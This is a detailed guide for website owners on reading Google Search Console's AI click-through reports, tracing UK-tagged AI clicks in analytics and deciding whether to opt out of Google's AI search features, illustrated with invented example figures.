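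He gives both rates for his own site, Search Engine Roundtable. Its AI rate was 0.7%, and its overall rate over the same period was 0.4%, which he called "really bad". The site therefore belongs to the half that does better in AI features, even though many owners would find its AI rate alarming. Since the overall rate includes AI clicks, the site's rate in the rest of Search must have been below 0.4%. If AI features supplied a quarter of its impressions, for example, that rate would be about 0.3%.

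Schwartz saw the same pattern at many sites similar to his, and the opposite at others, where the AI rate was far below the overall one. An invented group of four sites shows how such a mixture can fit Google's statement and still produce a very low pooled rate:

| Site | Overall impressions | Overall clicks | Overall rate | AI impressions | AI clicks | AI rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet-cleaning firm | 10,000 | 200 | 2% | 1,000 | 30 | **3%** |
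| Rug shop | 40,000 | 1,200 | 3% | 2,000 | 80 | **4%** |
| Newspaper | 200,000 | 8,000 | **4%** | 20,000 | 400 | 2% |
| Online dictionary | 5,000,000 | 50,000 | **1%** | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| **All four** | **5,250,000** | **59,400** | **1.13%** | **1,023,000** | **1,510** | **0.15%** |

Two of the four sites have a higher click-through rate in AI features than overall, so Google could truthfully report 50%. But the pooled AI rate is 0.15%, less than a seventh of the pooled overall rate. The firm and the shop make up half the sites but have 0.3% of the AI impressions.

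The dictionary's low rate makes sense because someone who asks what "wicking" means can read the definition in the AI Overview and has no reason to click, while someone with a ruined carpet may still want a cleaner. Schwartz similarly explains the spread by saying that the rate depends on the search, the content and whether the AI answer leaves a reason to click. He didn't test this, but it would account for large differences between sites that Google treats the same way.

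He also polled his followers on X and LinkedIn. More of them reported a higher rate in the overall report than in the AI report, but he said the difference was not large. The polls were still open when he wrote. They gave each respondent one vote regardless of traffic, which is closer to Google's way of counting than the pooled rate is. Their result is also closer to Google's 50%. But people chose whether to respond, and someone who manages a dozen sites had to give a single answer for all of them.

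### Search Engine Journal's two comparisons

Search Engine Journal also published a check of ten sites. In *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, Southern (2026) reported that the combined click-through rate from AI Overviews and AI Mode was less than half the rate from web search. This is more direct than Schwartz's comparison because it compares AI features with web search across all ten sites.

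It is not clear whether these were Schwartz's ten sites. An overlap is plausible because the number is the same and the two articles appeared about 15 hours apart. But Southern's came out first, and its comparison required a combined rate for web search, which Schwartz's article doesn't contain. It is safer not to treat the two checks as independent evidence, because if they share the largest site, both mostly describe that site's traffic.

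The comparison also has the same weakness as any pooled figure. If Southern added up the sites' clicks and impressions before dividing, one or two large sites could have produced the result, as the dictionary does in the table. Most of the ten sites could then still have had higher click-through rates in AI features than in web search, even with a combined AI rate below half the web rate.

Six days later, Southern (2026) reported a more detailed result in *Google AI CTR Beat Regular CTR By Page Type, Except On Homepages*. Across whole sites, AI features had a lower click-through rate than ordinary results. When the two were compared on the same pages, AI features had the higher rate for every type of page except homepages.

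This sounds contradictory, but the mix of pages can explain it. Many people reach a homepage by searching for the name of the business, and most of them intend to click. Suppose the carpet-cleaning firm has these figures:

| | Ordinary impressions | Ordinary clicks | Ordinary rate | AI impressions | AI clicks | AI rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homepage | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 100 | 5 | 5% |
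| Guides | 9,000 | 90 | 1% | 1,900 | 38 | 2% |
| **Whole site** | **10,000** | **390** | **3.9%** | **2,000** | **43** | **2.2%** |

The guides' click-through rate is twice as high in AI features as in ordinary results. Across the whole site, the rate is still much lower in AI features, because searches for the firm's name bring in 300 of the site's 390 clicks from ordinary results. An owner who looked only at the site's totals might conclude, contrary to the guides' own figures, that AI answers put readers off the guides.

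Southern's point matters even if it doesn't hold for every kind of site. Google's 50% figure comes from comparing whole sites, and that comparison is sensitive to how many people search for a business by name. A well-known brand may fall into the lower half for that reason alone, and a little-known site with good guides may fall into the upper half. Comparing individual pages removes much of this effect but has its own difficulties.

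### Publishers in Search and Discover

Wilson-Beales, who checked publishers' sites on the day of the release, found that Google's statement wasn't true of most of them. In Search, their AI click-through rate was usually lower than their overall rate. AI features brought "a noticeable minority" of web clicks at the typical site. He acknowledges that his sites aren't a fair sample of the web and doesn't say Google is wrong, but he advises publishers to check their own figures before repeating Google's in a board meeting.

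He also compared two periods and found that AI impressions in Search rose at every site, while click-through rates fell at most of them. A site can still gain readers when its rate falls. If a newspaper goes from 10,000 AI impressions at a 1% click-through rate to 15,000 at 0.8%, its clicks rise from 100 to 120. But that is an increase of only 20%, while impressions rose by 50%, so measuring its success by impressions would overstate the improvement.

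Wilson-Beales sorted the pages with the most AI clicks at two sites by publication date. At both sites, recent articles had higher AI click-through rates than older ones. The sites' overall Search figures showed the same pattern, so the cause may be that fresh news attracts clicks wherever Google links to it. Older articles still supplied a useful share of the AI clicks to those pages.

The higher rates at news sites may also include clicks on Top Stories, the row of headlines that Google has long shown for news, because this box can appear inside an AI Overview. Wilson-Beales cites data from the tracking company NewzDash on UK results for trending topics in July. Among the results with a Top Stories box, a sizeable minority had it inside the AI Overview. Google doesn't say in its help pages whether clicks on those headlines count as AI clicks. If they do, a newspaper could have a high AI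 rate because people click its headlines, even if almost nobody follows the links that support the AI summary. Wilson-Beales suggests taking screenshots of ten stories with high AI rates while they are live, to see where the links appear. The screenshots wouldn't show how Google counts the clicks, but they would show a publisher whether the question affects its own figures.

In Discover, the gap was much wider. At most of the publisher sites, AI features accounted for a large part of visibility but a much smaller part of clicks, and one site got almost no AI traffic there. These shares are uncertain because Google hasn't said whether the main Discover totals include the AI figures. For example, a newspaper might have 400,000 AI impressions and 2,000 AI clicks in Discover, while the main report shows 1 million impressions and 40,000 clicks. AI features would then account for 40% of its impressions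 if the main totals include them and 29% if they don't, but about 5% of its clicks either way. In a case like this one, the gap is large whichever way Google counts.

Wilson-Beales offers two explanations. People may learn enough from the AI feature in Discover that they don't open the article. Or Google may use these features mainly for stories that would have attracted few clicks anyway. Publishers can't tell from the reports which explanation is right, and only the first would mean that they had lost readers.

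Google's 50% figure is about its Search AI features, so the Discover results aren't evidence against it. A publisher that adds its Discover and Search figures together can't use the total to test Google's claim.

### What these samples can support

None of these checks used a random sample. Wilson-Beales looked at publishers, and Schwartz, a search news editor, polled his followers. Haynes (2026) analysed her own data in *Google's Generative AI Click Reports In GSC*, and Schwartz did the same for his site, Search Engine Roundtable. One owner's data can't show what is typical, and owners with striking results, good or bad, may also be more likely to share them.

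Even a random sample of ten sites would be too small to test Google's statement. Suppose exactly half of all qualifying sites have a higher click-through rate in AI features. About one in six random samples of ten sites would include three or fewer of them, so the rate could be lower in AI features at seven of the ten sites even if Google were right. A sample of only one kind of site is even weaker evidence, because whatever lowers the rate at one newspaper probably lowers it at the others.

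The checks are better evidence that click-through rates vary between sites, because a few examples can show this however Schwartz chose them. The AI click-through rate was 0.09% at one site and 4.74% at another, a fiftyfold difference. His own site and the publishers show that AI features have a higher click-through rate than Search overall at some sites and a lower one at others.

The samples don't provide a benchmark. Suppose an agency finds that the carpet-cleaning firm has an AI click-through rate of 0.7%. It could tell the firm that this is nearly five times the average, using Schwartz's pooled rate of 0.15%. It could also call the result ordinary, since his nine smaller sites had a pooled rate of 0.66%, or poor, since the simple average of all ten was at least 1.5%. All three comparisons draw on the same ten-site sample, and none accounts for what people were looking for when they saw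 the firm's links.

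## Comparing a page's AI and ordinary search results

A page's own results in ordinary search are a better benchmark for its AI click-through rate than an average across other sites. Both sets of figures cover the same content, and many of the searchers were probably looking for similar things. To compare them fairly, a site owner has to use the same settings in both reports and avoid simply subtracting one set of figures from the other.

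### Matching the two reports

The steps are the same for a single page and for a folder of similar pages:

1. Choose the page or folder. Look at the homepage separately, because searches for the firm's name distort the comparison.
2. Open the Search AI report and the overall report, and set the overall report's search type to "Web".
3. Select the same dates in both, preferably at least a month. Start no earlier than the first day in the AI report, and end before any preliminary data.
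4. Apply the same web address filter to both reports, so that Google counts by page in each.
5. Apply the same country and device filters. If most AI impressions came from phones and most ordinary ones from desktop computers, a gap between the rates might only reflect the difference between devices.
6. Write down the impressions and clicks from each report.
7. Repeat the steps for the section of the site that the page belongs to.

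The last step gives the page a fair comparison. Wilson-Beales advises publishers to judge news, explainers, reviews and lists each against its own overall click-through rate instead of the site's average. Suppose the carpet-cleaning firm has these figures for two sections:

| | Overall impressions | Overall clicks | Overall rate | AI impressions | AI clicks | AI rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
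| Guides | 9,000 | 90 | 1% | 2,000 | 30 | 1.5% |
| Price pages | 3,000 | 180 | 6% | 600 | 18 | 3% |
| **Both sections** | **12,000** | **270** | **2.25%** | **2,600** | **48** | **1.8%** |

The guides do better in AI features than they do overall, while the price pages do only half as well. Comparing both with the combined overall rate of 2.25% makes the guides seem to do badly in AI features and the price pages well.

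### Why subtraction gives the wrong answer

The overall report includes the AI data for Search, so its click-through rate covers both AI features and ordinary links. An owner who wants the rate for ordinary links alone can subtract the AI clicks from the overall total, but subtracting the AI impressions often gives the wrong number.

When the same results link to a page both in an AI Overview and as an ordinary result, Search Console records only one impression, according to a January 2026 answer from Mueller reported by PPC Land. This fits how Google calculates position. If a site appears at positions 2, 4 and 6 in one search, Google records only the highest, position 2, and then averages across searches. When Google added AI Mode to the overall report in June 2025, Mueller wrote on Bluesky that the topmost position still applied if a page or site appeared more than once, according to Search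 Engine Roundtable. Google has not published an example with an AI link and an ordinary link to the same page, but the one-impression rule is well enough supported to rely on.

Suppose 1,000 people search for help with a wine stain, and the firm's guide appears among the ordinary links every time. In 400 of those searches, the person also sees a link to the guide in an AI Overview. The guide gets 38 clicks, 8 of them from the AI link.

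| | Impressions | Clicks | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall report | 1,000 | 38 | 3.8% |
| AI report | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| Overall minus AI | 600 | 30 | **5%** |
| What the ordinary link really received | 1,000 | 30 | **3%** |

The subtraction removes 400 searches in which the ordinary link appeared, so the firm would conclude that people click the ordinary link 2.5 times as often as the AI link, when the true ratio is 1.5.

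The error grows as AI Overviews become more common. If 700 of the next 1,000 people see the AI link and the ordinary link still gets 30 clicks, subtracting the AI impressions leaves 30 clicks from 300 impressions, or 10%. The ordinary link's click rate would seem to have doubled, although it was 3% in both periods.

Subtracting clicks is safer because Google counts a click for each different link a person follows. If someone opens the guide from the overview, then goes back and opens it from the ordinary link, the overall report should show two clicks, one of them an AI click.

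### Finding a range for the ordinary rate

Subtracting AI impressions from the total works when they don't overlap with ordinary impressions. AI Mode impressions normally don't overlap, because the answer has no list of ordinary results beside it. There is also no overlap when a page appears in an AI Overview but not among the ordinary links. The reports don't show how many AI impressions overlap, but a site owner can work out the lowest and highest possible rates for ordinary results.

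Both calculations start by subtracting the AI clicks from the overall clicks. Dividing the result by the overall impressions gives the lowest possible click rate for the ordinary link, which is correct if every AI impression overlapped with an ordinary one. Dividing it by the overall impressions minus the AI impressions gives the highest possible rate, which is correct if none overlapped. For the wine-stain guide, the range is 3% to 5%. The AI rate of 2% is below that range, so the AI link did worse than the ordinary one however much they overlapped.

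If the AI link had received 16 clicks instead of 8, its rate would have been 4%, inside the range. The firm could not have told from the reports which link had the higher rate.

Sanchez gives enough figures to try this on a real site, a vehicle title and registration service that is a client of his agency. Between 5 September and 4 December 2026, the site had 60,500 AI impressions and 1,710 AI clicks, a rate of 2.8%. Its overall rate was 1.45%, and about half of its clicks came from AI features. That implies roughly 3,420 clicks from 236,000 impressions overall, and an ordinary rate between 0.7% and 1%. Sanchez compares the AI rate with the overall rate, which understates the difference between AI and ordinary links. The figures cover the whole site, though, so part of the difference may come from AI features linking to different pages.

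The overall report's average position is also a poor guide to where the ordinary link appeared. Every link in an AI Overview gets the position of the overview itself, usually 1. Suppose the wine-stain guide is always at position 8 among the ordinary results, and 400 of 1,000 people also see it in an overview at position 1. Its average position is then 5.2. If last year's average was 8, the owner would think the page had climbed, though the ordinary link hadn't moved. Taylor (2026) warned in *Google’s 'Generative AI' Search Console Data Is A Trap For Marketters* that this distortion could hide falls in traffic and revenue. Google's click data make such falls easier to notice but don't correct the position figure.

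### Four patterns of impressions and clicks

Once the settings match, the owner can look for pages that differ from others in their section. Suppose four of the firm's guides have these AI figures over three months:

| Guide | AI impressions | AI clicks | AI rate | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing red wine | 6,000 | 150 | 2.5% | Many impressions, many clicks |
| What "wicking" means | 5,000 | 5 | 0.1% | Many impressions, few clicks |
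| Drying a flooded carpet | 500 | 45 | 9% | Few impressions, many clicks |
| Cleaning carpet tiles | 200 | 1 | 0.5% | Few impressions, few clicks |

If the wine guide gets many impressions and many clicks in AI features, it may offer something the AI answer doesn't, such as photographs of the stain after each step. But Google may also have placed its link near the top of the answer, or people with a stained carpet may be willing to open almost any page about it. If the guide also has a higher click rate than the other guides in ordinary results, the page or its subject is the likelier explanation. If it stands out only in AI features, the link's placement is worth checking. The 150 clicks may not all come from extra readers, since some of these people might otherwise have clicked the ordinary link.

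**Many impressions, few clicks.** An AI answer can explain in a sentence that wicking is the return of a stain to the surface as a carpet dries, so few people need to open the guide. The link may also sit at the bottom of the answer, or Google may cite the guide for a minor point in answers about something else. One person's follow-up questions in AI Mode can also add impressions. If the guide's click rate in ordinary results is just as low, people probably want only a quick definition in both places. Rewriting the page to attract more AI impressions would then bring few readers.

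A guide to dealing with a flooded carpet may have **few impressions but a high click rate** because few people search for this help, but those who do may urgently need detailed instructions. The high rate could also come from how Google counts impressions. If the link is usually behind a "Show more" button, its impressions come only from people who pressed the button and were already looking for sources. If Google started showing the link without the button, impressions would rise and the rate would probably fall, even as the guide gained readers.

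Chance could also explain a difference in click rates when a page has very few clicks. A page with 2 clicks from 20 impressions has a rate of 10%, but one fewer click would halve it. Combining several months, or several similar pages, gives a steadier figure.

**Few impressions, few clicks.** The carpet-tile guide's ordinary impressions are the first thing to check. If they are low too, few people may be searching for the subject, or the page may rank poorly everywhere. If they are high, Google may rarely show AI answers for these searches, may prefer other sources in those answers, or may put the link where few people see it. In Search Engine Journal's *Google Now Reports AI Search Impressions. Here’s How To Read Them*, search consultant Carolyn Shelby suggests checking, among other things, whether the page answers a clear question directly and whether tabs, images or scripts hide important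 information. She adds that low AI visibility isn't automatically a problem, since some kinds of page are not useful for an AI answer.

### Fresh news and Top Stories

News sites need to allow for a story's age, since fresh articles tend to get more clicks per impression throughout Search. Suppose a newspaper's new articles have an AI rate of 3% and an overall rate of 6%, while its older articles have rates of 1% and 2%. The new articles get three times as many clicks per AI impression, but the AI rate is half the overall rate in both groups, so there is no sign that new articles have a greater advantage in AI features than in Search overall.

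Comparing articles at the same age is fairer still. The newspaper could use figures from each story's first seven days, then compare politics with sport, or short reports with long ones. Figures for a single calendar month would cover some stories in their first week and others long after most interest had passed.

The Top Stories box also complicates the comparison. When it appears inside an AI Overview, an article may be linked in the headlines, as a source for the AI summary, or both. Google hasn't said whether the headline links count.

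Schwartz quotes Google's definition of an AI click as one to a site "from a generative AI feature in Google Search". Read literally, this includes clicks on a Top Stories headline inside the overview. But Google could treat Top Stories as a separate element and exclude clicks on its links. The literal reading seems a little more likely, but it's too uncertain to base a decision on.

The answer could greatly change the reported click rate. Suppose an article's source link gets 80 clicks from 8,000 impressions, or 1%, while its headline link gets 220 clicks from 2,000 impressions in other searches. If Google counts both links, the AI report shows 300 clicks from 10,000 impressions, or 3%. The newspaper might then believe that readers often check the sources of AI summaries, when most of the clicks came from people choosing a headline.

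The screenshots Wilson-Beales recommends can help with this if the newspaper also records where the Top Stories box was. It could then compare stories that had the box inside the overview with stories that had it elsewhere on the page. If the first group had much higher AI rates but similar overall rates, Google would probably be counting the headline links. A few stories wouldn't be enough to tell, especially since the same search may give different results an hour later.

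### Comparing stories in Discover

Google doesn't clearly state whether the main Discover totals include the Discover AI data. Its launch announcement introduced AI reports for both Search and Discover, then said "This data is included in the overall performance report". That could refer to both, but the sentence goes on to describe the overall report as a view of a site's visibility in Google Search. Google's help page for the Discover AI report doesn't clarify this.

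Owners therefore can't safely add or subtract the two sets of Discover figures, but they can compare rates. Wilson-Beales suggests starting with the stories that have the most AI impressions and comparing each one's AI rate with its main Discover rate for the same dates. The stories with the widest gaps may have something in common, such as their topic, their format or how much their headlines reveal.

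For example, a story might have 10,000 impressions and 500 clicks in the main Discover report, and 4,000 impressions and 40 clicks in the AI report. Its click rate in AI features is 1%. If the main totals exclude AI features, its click rate elsewhere in Discover is 5%. If they include AI features, and Google counts each showing separately, the rate elsewhere is 7.7% (460 clicks from 6,000 impressions). The AI rate is much lower in either case, so the newspaper can investigate the story without knowing whether the main totals include AI features.

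### Advice from before the click data

Between June and December 2026, consultants had only impressions for judging the value of AI features, and several recommended combining them with clicks from the overall report. In June, Marie Haynes' *Tracking your performance in Google’s AI Overviews & AI Mode* proposed looking for pages with many AI impressions and many clicks in regular search, then asking an AI model what each page offered that the AI Overview didn't. Haynes expected the answer to be first-hand experience, original images or research, or more depth than a summary can give.

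Comparing a page's AI impressions with its overall clicks was a reasonable substitute for missing data on clicks from AI features, but it could pick the wrong pages. Suppose a firm's price list has 2,000 AI impressions and 400 overall clicks, and its wine guide has 6,000 AI impressions and 200 overall clicks. The price list looks like the better example of a page that people open despite the AI answer. But the firm might find from the new data that only 2 of the price list's 400 clicks came from AI features, compared with 150 of the wine guide's 200. Most visitors to the price list may have searched for the firm by name and never seen an AI answer.

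Haynes's question is still useful, but owners can now ask it about pages with many AI clicks. A better test would also include a similar page with many AI impressions but few clicks. If both pages have original photographs, the photographs probably aren't why people click.

Shelby said she would first study pages with many AI impressions but modest visibility in ordinary search. She suggested looking for direct answers, clear definitions, strong headings and original research. This may help an owner understand which pages Google links to, but some of these qualities could also reduce clicks. An AI model can easily summarise a clear definition, so the reader may not need to visit the page. An owner who copied the format of the firm's wicking guide could gain thousands of AI impressions and hardly any visitors.

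Shelby also warned against adding AI and ordinary impressions together or calculating a single click-through rate from both, because people encounter the links so differently. Her warning also applies to the overall report, whose click-through rate already combines the two.

In June, Suganthan, a blogger who writes about search, advised treating AI impressions as a measure of visibility, not traffic. The large differences in click-through rates between sites have since supported that advice. He also described the pages that appear often in AI answers as a map of what Google trusts a site for. Clicks can't confirm this, because they show what readers did, not why Google chose the page. A guide may have many AI impressions because many people ask about its subject.

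Shelby was cautious about crediting a rise in AI impressions to a change on the page, since demand, competing sources and Google's systems may change at the same time. Click data have the same problem, but they allow a more useful trial. The firm could rewrite five of its ten guides and compare AI clicks for both groups in the two months before and after. If clicks rose by 40% for the rewritten guides and 35% for the others, most of the increase probably had other causes.

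## Tracing AI clicks in a site's own analytics

Search Console records clicks but not what people do afterwards. If the wine-stain guide gets 150 AI clicks, the carpet-cleaning firm doesn't know whether those people read it, left after three seconds or booked a cleaner. To find out, the owner needs web analytics software, such as Google Analytics, which records what visitors do on a site.

Until December 2026, analytics software had no dependable way to identify visitors from AI features. It relies largely on the referrer, which Google's *Referrer URL* defines as the address of the page where the person clicked a link. Google Search passes on only its domain name, so a click in an AI Overview and a click on an ordinary result look the same to the site, according to LLMO's *Google προσθέτει ετικέτα στα κλικ από AI Overviews και AI Mode* (2026), an AI-written summary of trade press reports.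 Google uses the same referrer for image searches, as Agarwal (2018) announced in *An update to referral source URLs for Google Images*. Discover once had its own referrers, but Google no longer sends them consistently, according to *Why is Google Discover no longer visible as a separate traffic source?* by the analytics company Piano.

### The tag on UK clicks

On 1 December 2026, Google began tagging the links that people in the UK click in its AI features. The tag is a URL parameter, a short label at the end of a web address. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Added googsrc=ai-uk To UK Google Search AI Features*, quotes Google's help page, which gives the tag as `googsrc=ai-uk`. In Google's example, the address of a page about ramen ends in `/ramen?googsrc=ai-uk`. If an address already has parameters, Google puts the tag after them, so a filter should match `googsrc=ai-uk` without the question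 mark.

Google adds the tag to unpaid links in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover. Ads have the `gad_source` parameter instead, which is described in Google's *Traffic-source dimensions*. Google says the tag doesn't affect how it crawls, indexes or ranks pages. Schwartz attributes the change to the CMA's publisher requirement.

All the AI features share one value, so an owner can't tell whether a tagged visit began in an AI Overview, AI Mode or Discover. The search software company SISTRIX had assumed that the UK rules would bring parameters showing which search product a click came from. Google may have tested a more specific tag in October 2026, when Tom Pool, a LinkedIn user, posted screenshots of links in AI Overviews that ended in `?st_source=ai_overview`. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Testing Appending URL Tracking Parameters To Links In AI Overviews*, tried several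 browsers and couldn't reproduce the tagged links.

Montti (2026), in *Google Gemini Adds UTM Parameters For Referral Attribution*, reported that links in Gemini, Google's separate AI assistant, now include UTM parameters, a standard set of labels that analytics programs recognise automatically. The new Search tag isn't a UTM parameter. Marie Haynes saw tagged visits rise sharply on 2 December across several sites, and Google Analytics had filed them under "google / organic", its label for all unpaid visits from Google. An owner who doesn't search for the tag will therefore see nothing new in the usual traffic report.

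### Setting up the comparison

The steps below use Google Analytics, but other programs have similar functions.

1. **Check that the site keeps the tag.** Some sites redirect visitors or tidy up addresses in a way that strips parameters. Type the tag after the addresses of a few pages, open them, and see whether it stays in the address bar and later appears in the analytics data.
2. **Find the tagged visits.** The dimension "Landing page + query string", which Graphed's *What is LNKS GD in Google Analytics?* describes, lists the first page of each visit together with any parameters.
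3. **Build a segment**, a saved subset of visits, in which the landing page address contains `googsrc=ai-uk`.
4. **Require a Google referrer for the landing page.** Southern (2026), in *Google Explains How To Find Search Traffic In Analytics & Logs*, reported in November that a Google help page lists the referrer values that Search sends. Allow all of those values, but not every address containing "google", which could let in links from shared documents.
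5. **Build a second segment** of unpaid Google visits from the UK without the tag, for the same dates.
6. **Compare the two segments** on time spent, sign-ups or sales, using the same landing pages for both.

The second segment has to exclude visitors from other countries because their AI clicks have no tag. If the firm included visitors from Ireland or the United States, it would count some AI clicks as ordinary visits.

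In the fourth step, the "Page referrer" dimension gives a stricter check than the label "google / organic". Google Analytics tends to ignore direct visits when it assigns a source, so someone who first came from Google and later returns through a bookmarked, tagged link may still appear under that label.

An owner using server logs can search each request's address for the same parameter. Logs also include visits by automated programs, and they rarely show whether a visitor later booked or subscribed.

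### Shared links and the overcount

The tag stays in the address bar after the page opens. If a reader copies that address and posts it on X, everyone who follows the link arrives with the tag, even if they never saw the AI answer. Search Engine Journal's *Google's UK AI Click Tag Is Already Showing Up In Shared Links* (2026) reported on 4 December, three days after Google introduced the tag, that people were already sharing tagged links. LLMO relays the article's advice to check the referrer of each tagged visit and exclude visits from social networks and other websites.

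Suppose a newspaper has 10,000 tagged visits in a month and wants to know how many of those readers sign up for its newsletter:

| | Visits | Sign-ups | Sign-up rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged, with a Google referrer | 6,000 | 150 | **2.5%** |
| Tagged, from X and other websites | 3,000 | 15 | 0.5% |
| Tagged, with no referrer | 1,000 | 15 | 1.5% |
| **All tagged visits** | **10,000** | **180** | **1.8%** |
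| Other unpaid Google visits from the UK | 80,000 | 1,600 | **2%** |

With the referrer check, the newspaper counts 6,000 AI visits and finds that these readers sign up more often than other readers from Google. Without it, the newspaper would count 10,000 AI visits and conclude that these readers sign up slightly less often, because the count would include people who followed links on X, who lower the sign-up rate.

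The 1,000 visits with no referrer are harder to classify. Some may be AI clicks from people whose browser or privacy settings withhold the referrer, and others may come from bookmarks or links in private messages. Analytics software can't separate them. Adobe, for example, puts visits with no referrer under "Typed/Bookmarked", and some redirects produce the same label. The newspaper can calculate the sign-up rate with and without these visits. If all 1,000 were AI clicks, the AI segment would have 165 sign-ups from 7,000 visits, or 2.4%, which is still above 2%. The true number of AI visits in this example is between 6,000 and 7,000, so the unchecked figure is at least 43% too high.

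The newspaper should keep the no-referrer visits in a separate segment. If these visits' share of tagged visits grows over the months, more old links are probably circulating.

### Slower pages for tagged visitors

Gerry White, a search consultant, noticed another problem on 2 December. The tag was interfering with Cloudflare, a service that stores copies of web pages to deliver them faster. By default, Cloudflare treats an address with the tag and the same address without it as two different pages, as LLMO explains. Even if Cloudflare has a stored copy of the wine-stain guide, it may still have to fetch the page from the firm's server for the first visitor with a tagged link.

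This could distort the comparison, though it doesn't create false visits. If tagged pages load more slowly, some people will give up, and visitors from AI features will seem less interested than they are. The effect is probably greatest on pages with few AI clicks, where Cloudflare often has no recent copy of the tagged version.

Cloudflare's cache rules let a site choose which parameters count when Cloudflare looks for a stored copy. Leaving out `googsrc` fixes the delay, and the tag remains in the visitor's address bar, where the analytics software can read it. When Cloudflare delivers a stored copy, the request may never reach the firm's own server, so an owner who counts visits from server logs has to use Cloudflare's logs.

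### Judging the quality of the visits

The right measure depends on what the site is for. A newspaper may care most about subscriptions, a rug shop about orders and the carpet-cleaning firm about booking requests. Time spent on a site is easy to compare but hard to interpret. A visitor who learned from the AI answer that the stain needs a professional may open the firm's page, find the booking form and leave within 40 seconds, while another may spend five minutes on the guide because the instructions are confusing.

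Using the same landing pages for both segments keeps homepage visits from distorting the comparison, as they can with click-through rates. A firm with few visits can group all its guides together.

Some results come after the visit or happen off the site. If a visitor reads the guide on Monday and books by phone on Thursday, the booking won't appear in the tagged visit. The owner could ask callers how they found the firm, though many won't remember whether they clicked a link in an AI answer or one below it.

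The number of sign-ups matters as well as the rate. The newspaper's AI segment has the higher sign-up rate but accounts for only 150 of the 1,750 sign-ups in the two Google segments, or about 9%. A small site may need three or four months of data before its rates are steady enough to act on.

Google has claimed that clicks from AI features are higher quality than other clicks. A site owner with enough UK visitors can now check that claim for their own site.

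### What sites outside the UK can measure

Google adds the tag according to where the user is, not where the site is based. A newspaper in Toronto will therefore receive tagged AI clicks from readers in Manchester and untagged ones from readers in Toronto. Google warns on its help page that the tag covers only part of a site's AI traffic and refers owners to the AI reports in Search Console for the rest.

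The Toronto newspaper can set up the same segments and learn how its UK readers behave. It can't isolate its Canadian AI visitors, even by subtraction, because the remaining Google visits include AI clicks and ordinary clicks in unknown proportions.

Whether the UK result applies to visitors from other countries depends on the site. If the newspaper's British and Canadian readers open similar articles and see the same subscription offer, a higher sign-up rate among tagged UK visitors is weak but relevant evidence about the Canadians. A Canadian rug shop that doesn't deliver to Britain would get almost no sales from the tagged visits, but that would not be evidence about Canadian shoppers who came from AI Mode.

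Google hasn't announced tags for other countries. According to LLMO, the update log for Google's documentation is where any extension would appear.

### Why the totals don't match Search Console

Before comparing tagged visits with AI clicks, the owner should filter both AI reports in Search Console to the United Kingdom and add the Search and Discover clicks together, since the tag covers both. The comparison should start on 3 December 2026 or later, because Haynes saw tagged visits still building up on 2 December.

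The totals will still differ, for several reasons:

- Search Console counts clicks, and analytics software usually counts visits. Someone who opens two of the newspaper's articles from one AI answer makes two clicks but normally only one visit.
- If that person arrived through an ordinary link and clicked an AI link ten minutes later, the visit has an untagged landing page, so the segment misses it.
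- Many sites record visits only from people who accept analytics cookies. Some browsers block the software altogether, and some people leave before it loads.
- The referrer check removes real AI clicks that arrive without a referrer.
- Search Console's days follow Pacific Time, while a British site's analytics normally follow London time.

Most of these reasons make the tagged total lower than the Search Console figure, so a tagged total well above it suggests that the referrer check isn't working. Comparing the ratio between the two from month to month can also help reveal problems. Suppose the newspaper's AI reports show 7,500 UK clicks in a month and its segment has 6,000 visits, which is 80% of that figure. If the ratio is close to 80% again the next month, the newspaper can be fairly confident in its set-up. If it drops to 20%, a new redirect or consent banner is a more likely cause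 than a change in readers' behaviour.

The tag may also help show whether Google counts Top Stories headlines within an AI Overview as links in an AI feature. Someone in the UK can test this in about a minute by finding an AI Overview that contains a Top Stories box, clicking a headline and checking the address bar for the tag. If it's there, Google treats the headline as an AI feature link, at least for tagging. That wouldn't prove that Search Console counts the click the same way, but it would be better evidence than the wording of the help pages.

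## Deciding whether to opt out of AI features

Google's opt-out control lets an owner remove a site from its AI features but keep it in ordinary search results. The most useful starting point for the decision is the number of AI clicks in the reports. The site would lose fewer readers than that number suggests, because some of them would find an ordinary link to it instead.

### What the control does

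Google includes every site by default. The control is under Settings in Search Console. If the carpet-cleaning firm excludes its site, Google stops linking to it in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover, according to Google's *Search generative AI control*. Google also stops using the firm's pages for grounding, which means basing an AI answer on web pages found at the time of the search.

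After a site opts out, someone who asks about a wine stain, for example, will still see an AI overview, but Google will base it on other sites. Google warns that this overview may look similar to what the excluded site would have offered.

Google says it doesn't use the choice as a ranking signal in the rest of Search, and UK law forbids it to penalise sites that opt out. A shop's advertisements and its product listings in Merchant Center, Google's service for retailers, depend on separate settings. So does AI training. Before 2026, owners had only broader or unrelated tools:

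| Tool | What it withholds | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out control | Links and grounding in Google's AI search features | Ordinary results, AI training |
| Google-Extended | Training of Gemini models, and grounding in the Gemini app and Google's Vertex AI service | Ordinary results, links in AI Overviews and AI Mode |
| `nosnippet` | Text from the page in AI Overviews and in ordinary results | The ordinary link, without its extract |
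| `noindex` | The whole page, from all of Google Search | Nothing in Search |

The snippet controls predate AI Overviews, but Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* confirmed in January 2026 that they apply to the overviews too. However, a site that uses `nosnippet` also loses the text that helps people choose its ordinary link. Google-Extended, an instruction in a site's robots.txt file, covers future training but doesn't opt a site out of AI Overviews, though it is easy to mistake for a control that does. A publisher that wants to stay out of both AI answers and future training needs to use it together with the new control. Even then, according to PPC Land (2026), Google told the CMA that it can't remove material its models have already learned from.

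Google began testing the control on some UK sites on 3 June 2026 and started acting on owners' choices on 17 June. Some US accounts had it in July, according to Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google’s AI Search Features Means Now*. Schwartz reported the control's worldwide release on 31 August.

### Excluding part of a site

The control applies to each property separately, so the firm can register its folder of guides as its own property and exclude only that. By default, a property inherits the setting of the nearest property above it whose owner has made a choice. If the firm excludes its whole domain, the guides are normally excluded too, unless a colleague has given them their own setting. The firm may want to check every registered property after a change.

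A property for addresses that begin with "www" doesn't cover the same pages at addresses without it, but a domain property covers both.

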